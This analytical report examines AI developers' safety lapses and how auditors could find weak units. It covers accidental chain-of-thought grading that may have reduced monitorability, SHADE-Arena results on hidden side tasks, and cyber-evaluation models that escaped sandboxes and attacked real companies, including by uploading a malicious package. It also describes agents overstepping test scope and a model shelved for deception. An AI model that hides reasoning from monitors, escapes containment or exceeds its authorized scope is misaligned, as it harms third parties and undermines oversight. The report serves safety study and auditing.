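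In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later insurance claims. It found that multi-factor authentication worked well only when a company used it for all remote logins, all administrator accounts and all sensitive data. This roughly fits the weakest-link rule, since protecting most of the ways in doesn't help much against an attacker who tries them all. But companies with complete coverage were only 1.4 times less likely to have a successful attack. The companies also reported their own coverage, and Change's owners might well have described theirs as complete.

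All of these comparisons are between whole organizations. Testing the weakest-unit claim directly would require records from many companies of how each unit was working before anything went wrong. Researchers could then check whether breaches began in the worst units more often than those units' number and value to an intruder would predict. Companies rarely publish such records, but a company that kept them could run a version of the test on its own near misses, provided that someone outside the units had recorded their condition beforehand.

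## A worked case: training environments that broke a rule on grading models' reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep a model's written reasoning away from whatever scores the model during training, and both have admitted that they sometimes failed. These failures are a useful test of the weakest-team idea because any group that builds training environments could break the rule without the others noticing. Both companies have also estimated how much of their training was affected, whereas the companies in the breach reports rarely said how many of their other systems had the same weakness.

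### Why the grader shouldn't see the reasoning

Modern models usually write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another AI model read it, for signs that the model intends to cheat or deceive. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to a coding model's reasoning and actions was very successful at flagging attempts to get around the tests the model had to pass, and argued against putting strong training pressure on chains of thought.

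The grader in a training environment may be a simple program that checks the result or another AI model that judges it. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it can't fix a bug, so it will fake the test result, and then does so. A grader that reads this plan will probably give a low score. Over many attempts, the model could learn to stop cheating or to cheat without writing down the plan. Either would raise its score, and someone reading its reasoning afterwards couldn't easily tell which it had learned.

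If the grader never receives the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to make it look good. The rule is simple to state, but every environment has its own grader, so someone has to apply it correctly in each one.

### Three episodes at Anthropic

The earliest episode involved Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) assessed that model's potential for sabotage in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and METR reviewed the assessment. Anthropic acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Staff had misunderstood one another about this, which became clear only when METR asked questions. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, attributes the episode to unclear priorities, since Anthropic apparently hadn't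 decided whether it wanted to avoid grading models' reasoning.

In December 2025, Anthropic amended its technical report on Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). The rule was on public record by then, but that doesn't show that every group building environments knew about it.

Anthropic then broke the rule in two ways while training the next model, Opus 4.6. One technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks even this small exposure could have affected the model's behavior, because the last stage of training may have an unusually large influence. It argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process once it noticed the error.

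The other error was much larger, and Anthropic disclosed it in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it lasted through the training of at least three models.

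Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks for a model at that level of capability, but wrote that they "reflect a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models."

In August 2026, Anthropic published new estimates of how many episodes with exposed reasoning it had trained on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and describes them as lower bounds. The earlier figure for Opus 4.7 appears in a reader's comment on the forum version of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*.

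| Model | Earlier estimate | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% for the small error; none for the larger one | 0.2% |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Much lower than Opus 4.7 | 0.27% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | 2.7% |

It isn't clear why the estimates for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 fell. Anthropic may have discarded some of the exposed episodes before training on them, or it may have changed how it counted. The increase from 0.27% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more troubling, since Anthropic had known about the problem for some time. The company admits that it has thought before that it had removed almost every source of exposure, and then found more.

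Anthropic aims to bring the share below 0.1% with its new controls, according to a news report carried by Webull. Even 0.1% would be more than ten times the share in the small Opus 4.6 error.

### Whether the exposure did any damage

A grader that only checks whether a spreadsheet total is correct will give the same score whether or not it receives the reasoning. One reader of Redwood's essay argued that Anthropic's error was therefore harmless because the affected tasks had checkable results. Another replied that an AI grader would naturally mark down a stated plan to cheat, even if asked only to judge whether the model had completed the task. The reply seems at least partly right, since Anthropic says that preference models (AI models that score responses) received the reasoning in some cases.

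A test called SHADE-Arena provides some evidence of damage. In it, a model has to carry out a secret task alongside its ordinary one without a monitor noticing. When writing long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. In April, Anthropic was unsure how much the exposure had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that by August, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially reduced how well people could monitor the model through its reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

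But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could have made it better at keeping secrets anyway. Opus 4.8 had far less exposure than Opus 4.7, but its success rate on SHADE-Arena was not significantly different. Either the exposure matters less than Anthropic thinks, or its effects last. They could last because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out may pass from one model to the next.

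Anthropic also tested whether the model was hiding a code in its reasoning. It replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. A paraphrase would have destroyed a code that depended on the exact wording, so the model evidently wasn't using one, at least in mathematics.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them. He doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. He suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer, and sometimes reasons in its answer. Anthropic does grade answers, so what Claude learns from that grading could carry over to its reasoning.

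Another reader of the essay wondered whether Mythos Preview controls what it writes in its reasoning differently on software tasks than on the three exposed kinds of task. An assessor could usefully test this. If the model had become more guarded only on office and computer-use tasks, the damage would have been roughly limited to the areas with faulty environments. If it had become more guarded everywhere, a few environments would have affected the whole model, including the parts that other groups had trained correctly.

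### OpenAI's automated scan

OpenAI had a standing policy against grading chains of thought, and Redwood, in its essay on Anthropic, congratulated OpenAI for seemingly keeping to it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. It found this by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading automatically. AI graders had seen the models' reasoning in part of the training for several released models.

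These models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* puts the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5% of attempts. The percentages don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic did worse, because the effect also depends on how much the reasoning influenced each grader's scores and on how much training each company did.

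Before the scan, a count of known violations would not have included these cases. An assessor relying on reports from the groups building the environments could have concluded that every group was following the rule.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards they gave. Its *monitorability score*, a measure of how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately put training pressure on chains of thought to see how much pressure was needed to change them. All but one of these experiments affected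 more samples than the accident had in any released model.

OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and added answers to the most important questions Redwood raised. Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its main reservation was that small effects could still matter in such a large training run. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of attempts because their instructions differ slightly. OpenAI's comparison could therefore miss a grader that changed its verdict 1% of the time because of something in the reasoning.

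Redwood used rough numbers to show why even a 1% rate could matter. If training GPT-5.4 Thinking involved ten trillion tokens, and graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of them and reacted to it 1% of the time, that would affect 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to measure how quickly training makes reasoning less informative. OpenAI knows the real scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

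The monitorability score might also miss a rare but important change. Redwood imagines a model whose reasoning mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and which loses reward each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, which would leave the score unchanged. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed this kind of admission at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought the imagined case was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

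Redwood was fairly reassured, but it also said that OpenAI's evidence wouldn't convince someone who suspected the company of reporting selectively. This limits what outsiders can conclude from the disclosure.

### Did a weak team cause it?

Redwood Research suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that Anthropic's errors may have happened because many teams were building environments in parallel. Any of them could have exposed the reasoning by mistake, and perhaps nobody was directly responsible for preventing it. A reader guessed that the engineers who release software and the safety staff weren't talking to each other.

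The 8% error looks local in that it affected three areas and apparently no others, much like the earlier example in which nine groups monitored every run and a tenth monitored none. But Anthropic identified the areas by kind of task, not by team. One group may build environments in all three areas, or several groups may work in each. A fault in grading code shared by only some environments would produce the same pattern, however careful the groups using it were.

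When a company has many groups, several are likely to make the same mistake by chance, as with the lapses that investigators find after a breach. If Anthropic had 30 groups and each had a 10% chance of exposing the reasoning, three would do so on average, even if no group was worse than the rest.

Anthropic called the 8% error "a technical error", which slightly suggests a single fault, but it later found more sources, which suggests several. In August it partly blamed poor communication between teams for a different mistake, training models on transcripts it had meant to filter out. This shows that Anthropic is willing to blame coordination between teams, so if it didn't do so for the 8% error, it may not have thought coordination was the problem, or may not have investigated.

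Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, since reading 100 random samples would probably have been enough. It also estimates that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Such a check could change only the reasoning in an attempt and test whether the score changed. These are an outsider's estimates and may be too low. But if they are even roughly right, the 8% error reflects who was responsible for checking more than the skill of the groups that built the environments.

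Redwood doesn't consider the lapses typical of how Anthropic does its safety work. Anthropic relied little on chains of thought when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting the chains of thought wasn't a top priority. Redwood thinks the company tries harder on the more central parts of its safety plan. If so, an assessor shouldn't use these errors to judge, for example, how well Anthropic guards its model weights. But leaders usually set priorities, so this explanation is a reason not to blame one weak team. Anthropic's own admission is also harsher than Redwood's view, since it covers errors in four kinds of process.

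The Opus 4 episode is the easiest to classify. The rule was missing, because Anthropic had no clear one, or at least its staff didn't agree on what it was.

The small Opus 4.6 error could have come from a local departure from the rule or from a defect in a shared tool. A defect in a widely used tool would probably have exposed more than 0.01% of samples, so a local departure seems somewhat more likely, perhaps in a few environments that Anthropic added late in training.

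The 8% error best fits the explanation that nobody was responsible for enforcing the rule. Anthropic had already stated its practice publicly, but it noticed the small error in Opus 4.6 while missing the larger one in the same model, and it kept finding new sources of error afterwards. The main alternative explanation is a shared defect. The two explanations could both be true if a fault in common code lasted because nobody was checking for it.

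OpenAI had a policy, and Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff put a lot of effort into enforcing it, so a missing rule is a less likely explanation there. Redwood describes the graders and the affected models but not the groups that set them up, so the cause could be a defect shared across groups or a departure from the policy by particular ones. Since OpenAI and Anthropic made the same mistake, it seems easy to make, even for a team that isn't unusually careless.

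To tell whether weak teams were to blame, an assessor would need a list of every environment, showing who built it, what grading code it used and whether the grader received the reasoning. If the faulty environments came from many groups but used the same code, the cause was probably a shared defect. If they came from one or two groups that had written their own code, while the other groups had kept the reasoning from the grader, that would be good evidence that the problem was specific to those groups. An assessor would also need to ask whether those groups knew about the rule, because the misunderstanding over Opus 4 shows that staff at Anthropic could be unclear about it.

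## Reading other incident disclosures by AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought, which nobody outside the two companies could have seen. Other failures at AI developers reached strangers' computers or the public. For each case, an assessor can ask which rule applied, who broke it, whether other units followed it and whether a central check backed up the rule. It also matters who found the failure and how long that took, since a developer that learns of its failures from outsiders probably knows little about how its own units work.

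### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All four developers had used test environments from the same contractor, Irregular, which measures models' hacking ability before release.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and put no limits on where it could look. But the machines did have internet access.

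Irregular gave one fictional target a name that matched a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

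The other developers gave less detail. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed another company's internal systems. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google's Gemini got into three organizations' systems in May, guessing passwords in one run and using credentials it found in public repositories in the other two.

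It is hard to find a clear rule that the contractor, Irregular, broke. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the internet access was unintentional, but that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers. Apparently the two companies had no reliable way to settle whether an environment should be sealed and who would check that it was, so the failure seems mostly due to a missing rule.

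Anthropic was responsible for the gap too. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run at least several thousand simulations, which can't have left much time for checking. Irregular doesn't say who set those deadlines, but its customers presumably had some influence over them.

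Anthropic was tightening security elsewhere at the time. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security drive, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It concedes that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. This resembles the earlier example of a scanner that covered 95% of units but not the dangerous one.

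Anthropic also says that its internal security did not contribute to these incidents, which may be true of its own clusters. But a developer that hires a contractor to test a model with reduced safeguards still has to make sure the contractor can contain the model, so the incidents reflect on Anthropic's safety practice.

### Whether other testers had the same fault

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September, Anthropic reported that this wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else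 as severe. The same contractor had built the environments for all four incidents.

This is some of the best evidence in any of these disclosures that one unit was worse than the others, but it is limited because Anthropic didn't say how many tests each contractor had run. If Irregular ran most of the tests that asked a model to attack a realistic company, it would probably have had most of the incidents even if it was no more careless than the others.

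Harm was also rare even where the internet was open. Irregular says fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, another tester whose setup had the same fault could run 1,000 simulations and have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no incidents. An assessor should therefore count the environments that had an open internet connection rather than those that caused harm. Anthropic's scan looked for signs of internet access, so the company may be able to produce that count, but it published only the number of severe cases.

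The contractor may have had the weakest safety practice, but Anthropic's in-house tests had related problems. When Anthropic checked recent in-house tests, it found no model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems without permission. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in July. It had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools, but hadn't told them how they could use it. So AISI was also missing a rule, in its case about how to use the internet rather than whether to have access. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data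 transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, whereas Irregular's customers noticed nothing for months.

Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that several incidents can share a root cause without being one incident. Woodward also points out that Irregular explains the matching name in three ways: human oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and the possibility that a matching website appears after the test is written. Irregular's plan to recheck names before every run would mainly help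 with the third.

### Warnings at OpenAI that did not stop the tests

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face started in a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. They got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

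People inside OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and also saw some cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, but OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on July 4. The leaders who handled that outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed on July 7. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in, three days before OpenAI's own alert led OpenAI to the cause.

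OpenAI doesn't name the team that saw the signs in May or say whom it told. A missing rule combined with a shared defect explains the incident better than a weak team failing to report a danger. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, so the old rules were probably unclear. The defect was shared because many research workloads used the same faulty service.

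A central check raised an alert on June 27, but the human response to it failed. Anthropic describes a similar problem in training, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. The chance that a check misses a failure, q in the earlier formulas, therefore has to include the chance that people ignore its alerts. If a scanner catches 90% of failures and staff act on 70% of its alerts, the check stops only 63% of failures.

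The next table shows how long it took to find four of the testing failures. A failure counts as found once it led somebody to stop the tests or investigate them properly, so the signs that OpenAI's team saw in May don't count.

| Incident | Began | Found | Who found it | Public account of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in an Irregular test | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | September 9 |
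| Gemini in Irregular tests | May 2026 | Google learned of it at the end of July | Somebody outside Google | September 18 |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | May 26, when agents first reached the internet through Artifactory | July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | July 21 |
| Models in the AISI test | July 25 | July 28 | AISI's security monitoring | August 4 |

### The change to Grok's instructions

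The clearest case of someone breaking a rule comes from xAI. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The change violated xAI's internal policies and bypassed its review process.

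Users noticed within hours, mostly because the replies were so strange. A subtler change might have lasted much longer.

One person broke a rule, and the effect reached the public at once. This looks like a local departure, but something similar had happened three months earlier, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said the employee had made that change without asking anyone. A review that an employee can skip is not much of a central check, and this weakness applied to everyone with access to the prompt.

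xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The first promise is the most relevant to differences between teams, because a locked system gives the careless employee and the careful one the same protection. xAI could also have counted how many earlier changes had skipped review. If there were only two, the local explanation would be fairly convincing. If there were dozens, the company had a rule that people didn't follow.

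### Suppliers and publishing systems

Several security lapses at AI developers began outside the teams that build models. In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that tracked how people used OpenAI's developer website, and limited data about some of OpenAI's business customers leaked. According to BeyondMachines, OpenAI emphasized that this wasn't a breach of its own systems. That distinction matters little to customers whose details leaked, because OpenAI had chosen to send the data to Mixpanel.

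In April 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its automated build jobs had downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a software tool that many companies use, which attackers had published. Abraham (2026) reports in *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool* that OpenAI said it was protecting the process that certifies its Mac apps as genuine, and had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in the job, which hadn't been limited to a known version of the software it used. The malicious tool was a defect shared across many companies, but OpenAI's exposure depended on how somebody had set up one job. If OpenAI's other jobs had the right setting, this would be one of the better examples of a weak unit.

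Anthropic made two publishing mistakes within about a week in March 2026. Human error in setting up its content management system left unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. Then a release of its coding tool, Claude Code, included internal source code, a mistake Anthropic also attributed to human error. Different teams probably manage a company's blog and its software releases, so the two mistakes may be largely unrelated. In both cases, though, nothing outside the team stopped the material from going out.

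A contractor may also have exposed the Mythos model itself. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of unauthorized users had accessed it, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

None of these lapses did damage on the scale of the Change Healthcare breach. They suggest that a list of units should include suppliers and people who publish things, even though they may never have thought of safety as part of their job. The lapses don't show that such units are more careless than research teams, because outsiders can spot a leaked blog post much more easily than an unmonitored training run.

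### A release that OpenAI stopped

A central check stopped a release in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, confirmed this. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

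The tests came after every team's work, so it didn't matter to the public which team had caused the problem or whether any team had been careless. This is the main argument against the weakest-team view of safety, and here the tests worked when delay was expensive.

One success isn't enough to estimate how often the check works. An assessor would need to know how many unsafe models reached the tests and how many of those passed. The check also wouldn't have stopped the model that broke into Hugging Face, because that model was never meant for release.

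### Sorting the disclosures

The table sorts the cases into the four kinds of failure. Some of the classifications are close to guesses, because a single missing fact could change them.

| Case | Best fit | Also plausible | What the disclosure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests at Anthropic | Missing rule | Shared defect | How many tests each contractor ran, and how many had open internet access |
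| Irregular's tests at Meta | Missing rule | Shared defect | The name of the company affected and most other details |
| Irregular's tests at Google | Missing rule | Shared defect | Whether anyone at Google had checked the environments |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Missing rule | Shared defect | Which team saw the signs in May, and whom it told |
| Grok's instructions | Local departure | Organization-wide weakness | Who made the change, and how many others had skipped review |
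| Mixpanel | Too little information | Missing rule | What security OpenAI required of its suppliers |
| Axios | Shared defect | Local departure | How many other build jobs had the same setting |
| Anthropic's publishing mistakes | Missing rule | Local departure | Whether either team had skipped a required check |
| Unauthorized access to Mythos | Too little information | Local departure | How the users got in, and whether other vendors had the same gap |
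| GPT-6.1 Astra | None, because the check held | | The test scores, and what made the model worse |

Missing rules are the most common type of failure in these disclosures, and only the Grok case is best described as a local departure. This is some evidence against the idea that AI developers mostly fail because one team ignores rules that the others follow. However, companies chose what to publish in nearly all of these cases, and they may find it easier to admit that they had no clear rule than that their staff ignored one.

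### How voluntary disclosure distorts the picture

The number of failures a developer publishes is the number that occurred multiplied by the share it finds and the share of those it discloses. Suppose one developer has 10 failures in a year, finds 80% of them and publishes all of those it finds. Another has 20, finds 20% and publishes a quarter of those. The first will publish eight failures and the second only one, so the second will look eight times safer by published count even though it had twice as many failures.

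The Irregular tests show this happening, since four developers had much the same problem with the same contractor. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found within a week. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it withdrew its claims about what the models had believed and concluded that they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also released the full transcript of the PyPI attack.

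Meta confirmed its incident after a news site reported it (Fortune, 2026). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement very brief and vague. Google confirmed its three intrusions 50 days after Anthropic's first disclosure, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google had thought they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Anthropic published more pages of admitted fault than either company, but this shows only that it looked harder and said more, not that it was the worst of the three.

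Disclosures also tend to prompt other disclosures. OpenAI connected its own alert to Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's admission then led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the Irregular incidents the next day. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, some of these failures might still be unknown. The lack of similar reports before July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that such failures weren't happening, especially since at least one dates from January. New legal duties to report incidents may reduce this problem, but only for failures that companies detect.

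Few of the disclosures name the unit responsible. OpenAI mentions "an internal team", and Anthropic cites a culture of blameless reviews and says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A good argument for blameless reviews is that people report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment. But developers name outside companies much more readily than their own teams. CTV News reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and OpenAI named Mixpanel. Readers who rely only on published incidents will therefore tend to conclude that contractors and suppliers are the weak units, partly because those are the only units the disclosures name.

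## Listing the units and securing access for an external audit

An *external auditor* is an independent body that uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practice. To measure how much practice varies between units, the auditor needs a complete list of them before choosing which to examine. Published accounts of incidents are a poor guide to that choice because they mostly name contractors and suppliers.

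Leaving one unit off the list can make an audit greatly underestimate a company's risk. In the earlier example of the uneven company, an auditor who overlooked the one bad unit and measured the other 19 perfectly would put the company's risk at 1.9% instead of 9.8%. The list would include 95% of the units but omit the one that accounts for 81% of the expected failures.

Managers can easily leave a unit off the list by accident. Equifax's mailing list for the Apache Struts warning left out the developer who most needed to see it. Anthropic's first search for incidents in cybersecurity tests missed one because the search left out the set of runs that contained it. Managers who forget to list a unit may also forget to supervise it, so safety practice in the missing units could well be worse than average.

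### Building the list

An auditor can start with an organization chart, but it shows only who reports to whom and may omit several kinds of unit.

| Kind of unit | Why the chart may omit it | Where an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor that runs tests or grades answers | Its staff report to managers at another firm | Payments, contracts and guest accounts |
| Group using an internal-only model | The model has no product team | Computing records for that model |
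| Acquired business | The chart may show it as a single box | Its own login systems, servers and code |
| Fleet of AI agents | Agents aren't employees | Accounts that programs use, and computing bills |

Access rights are probably the best record to start with. The auditor picks a dangerous ability, such as copying the model's weights, launching a training run or editing a chatbot's standing instructions, and asks which accounts have it. Some of these accounts will belong to programs, including AI agents. Each one needs a human owner, and the auditor keeps any account without one on the list until somebody claims it.

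Computing budgets help the auditor find internal models and agent fleets, because anything that trains or runs a large model uses chips that somebody pays for. The auditor can add up the chip-hours used by every known unit and compare the sum with the company's total. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the systematic version of this *compute accounting*. They propose it mainly for finding undisclosed training runs and warn that it is technically hard to do well. Even a very small gap can be serious, because copying weights takes hardly any computing, and a group that uses 0.1% of the chip-hours could still have the worst-guarded copy.

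Code ownership records can help an auditor identify which teams to check against rules about how things are built. Many software companies keep a file listing who must approve changes to each part of their code, and the change history shows who makes them. For the rule against grading a model's reasoning, these records would show which environments use the same grading code. The auditor would need to know this to tell whether violations came from a defect in shared code or from one group's carelessness.

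A contractor that works on its own machines may not appear in any of these records, so the auditor also needs a list of suppliers that shows what money, data or model access the company gave each one. Mixpanel would have been on OpenAI's list because OpenAI sent it customer data.

The records list accounts, projects and folders, which the auditor must group into units according to who decides how to carry out a given rule. If one engineer chooses the monitoring settings for five environment projects, those projects are one unit for the monitoring rule. If a team runs three fleets of agents and a different person writes the instructions for each, the fleets may be three units. A company can therefore have a different list of units for each rule, and every list needs a date because teams and projects change often.

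Comparing two lists gives a rough idea of how many units are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose access records list 40 units and computing records list 35, with 28 units on both lists. The computing records include 28 of the 40 units in the access records, or 70%. If they also include 70% of all units, the company has about 35/0.7, or 50. The two lists together contain 47 units, so about three are missing from both.

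That estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a unit more likely to be on the other. It probably does, since a contractor with its own machines and accounts would be missing from both. The true number is therefore probably above 50.

Developers may already have much of this information. To restart its research clusters after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to review workloads one at a time, which presumably meant finding someone responsible for each. An internal audit team could keep such a list current. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer could set up such a team. Brundage and colleagues think internal auditors are too close to the company to provide credible assurance by themselves. But maintaining a list is a smaller task than providing assurance, and an external auditor can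 check the list by picking accounts and computing jobs at random and seeing whether their owners are on it.

### Judging the whole by a part

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a developer as a whole, because findings that are accurate for the part audited can be wrong for the company. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen.

The audit problem most relevant to weak teams is *portfolio blindness*, in which an audit covers the most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume that the rest are similar. Developers also run research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a much riskier system.

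*Configuration drift* happens when a company changes a system's filters, tools or instructions after the audit, or when the audited version differs from the one in use. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, much as a method that was safe in one CDC laboratory became dangerous when another borrowed it. The fourth error is a mismatch between security boundaries. A company may protect its public product well but its model weights badly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards.

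Brundage and colleagues mostly discuss systems, but portfolio blindness applies equally to teams. Managers who choose which teams an auditor meets will probably choose ones they are proud of. They may do this without intending to deceive, because those teams are also likely to have the best records and the most time for visitors.

The paper argues from how developers work and doesn't count audits that went wrong in this way, but the Irregular tests illustrate the danger. After Anthropic tightened controls on its own clusters in spring 2026, an auditor who inspected only those clusters could have given a favorable and accurate report while a contractor was testing Anthropic's models on machines with open internet access.

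### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much an audit can prove. At higher levels, auditors see more information and rely less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | What auditors still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, an organization chart, written statements by the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of the company's statements are true |
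| AAL-2 | Months | Some of a model's internal outputs, computing records, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | The sampled areas are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Several years, continuously | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring tools work, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
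| AAL-4 | Continuous | Training data, weights, hardware and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | The hardware suppliers and cryptographic tools are sound |

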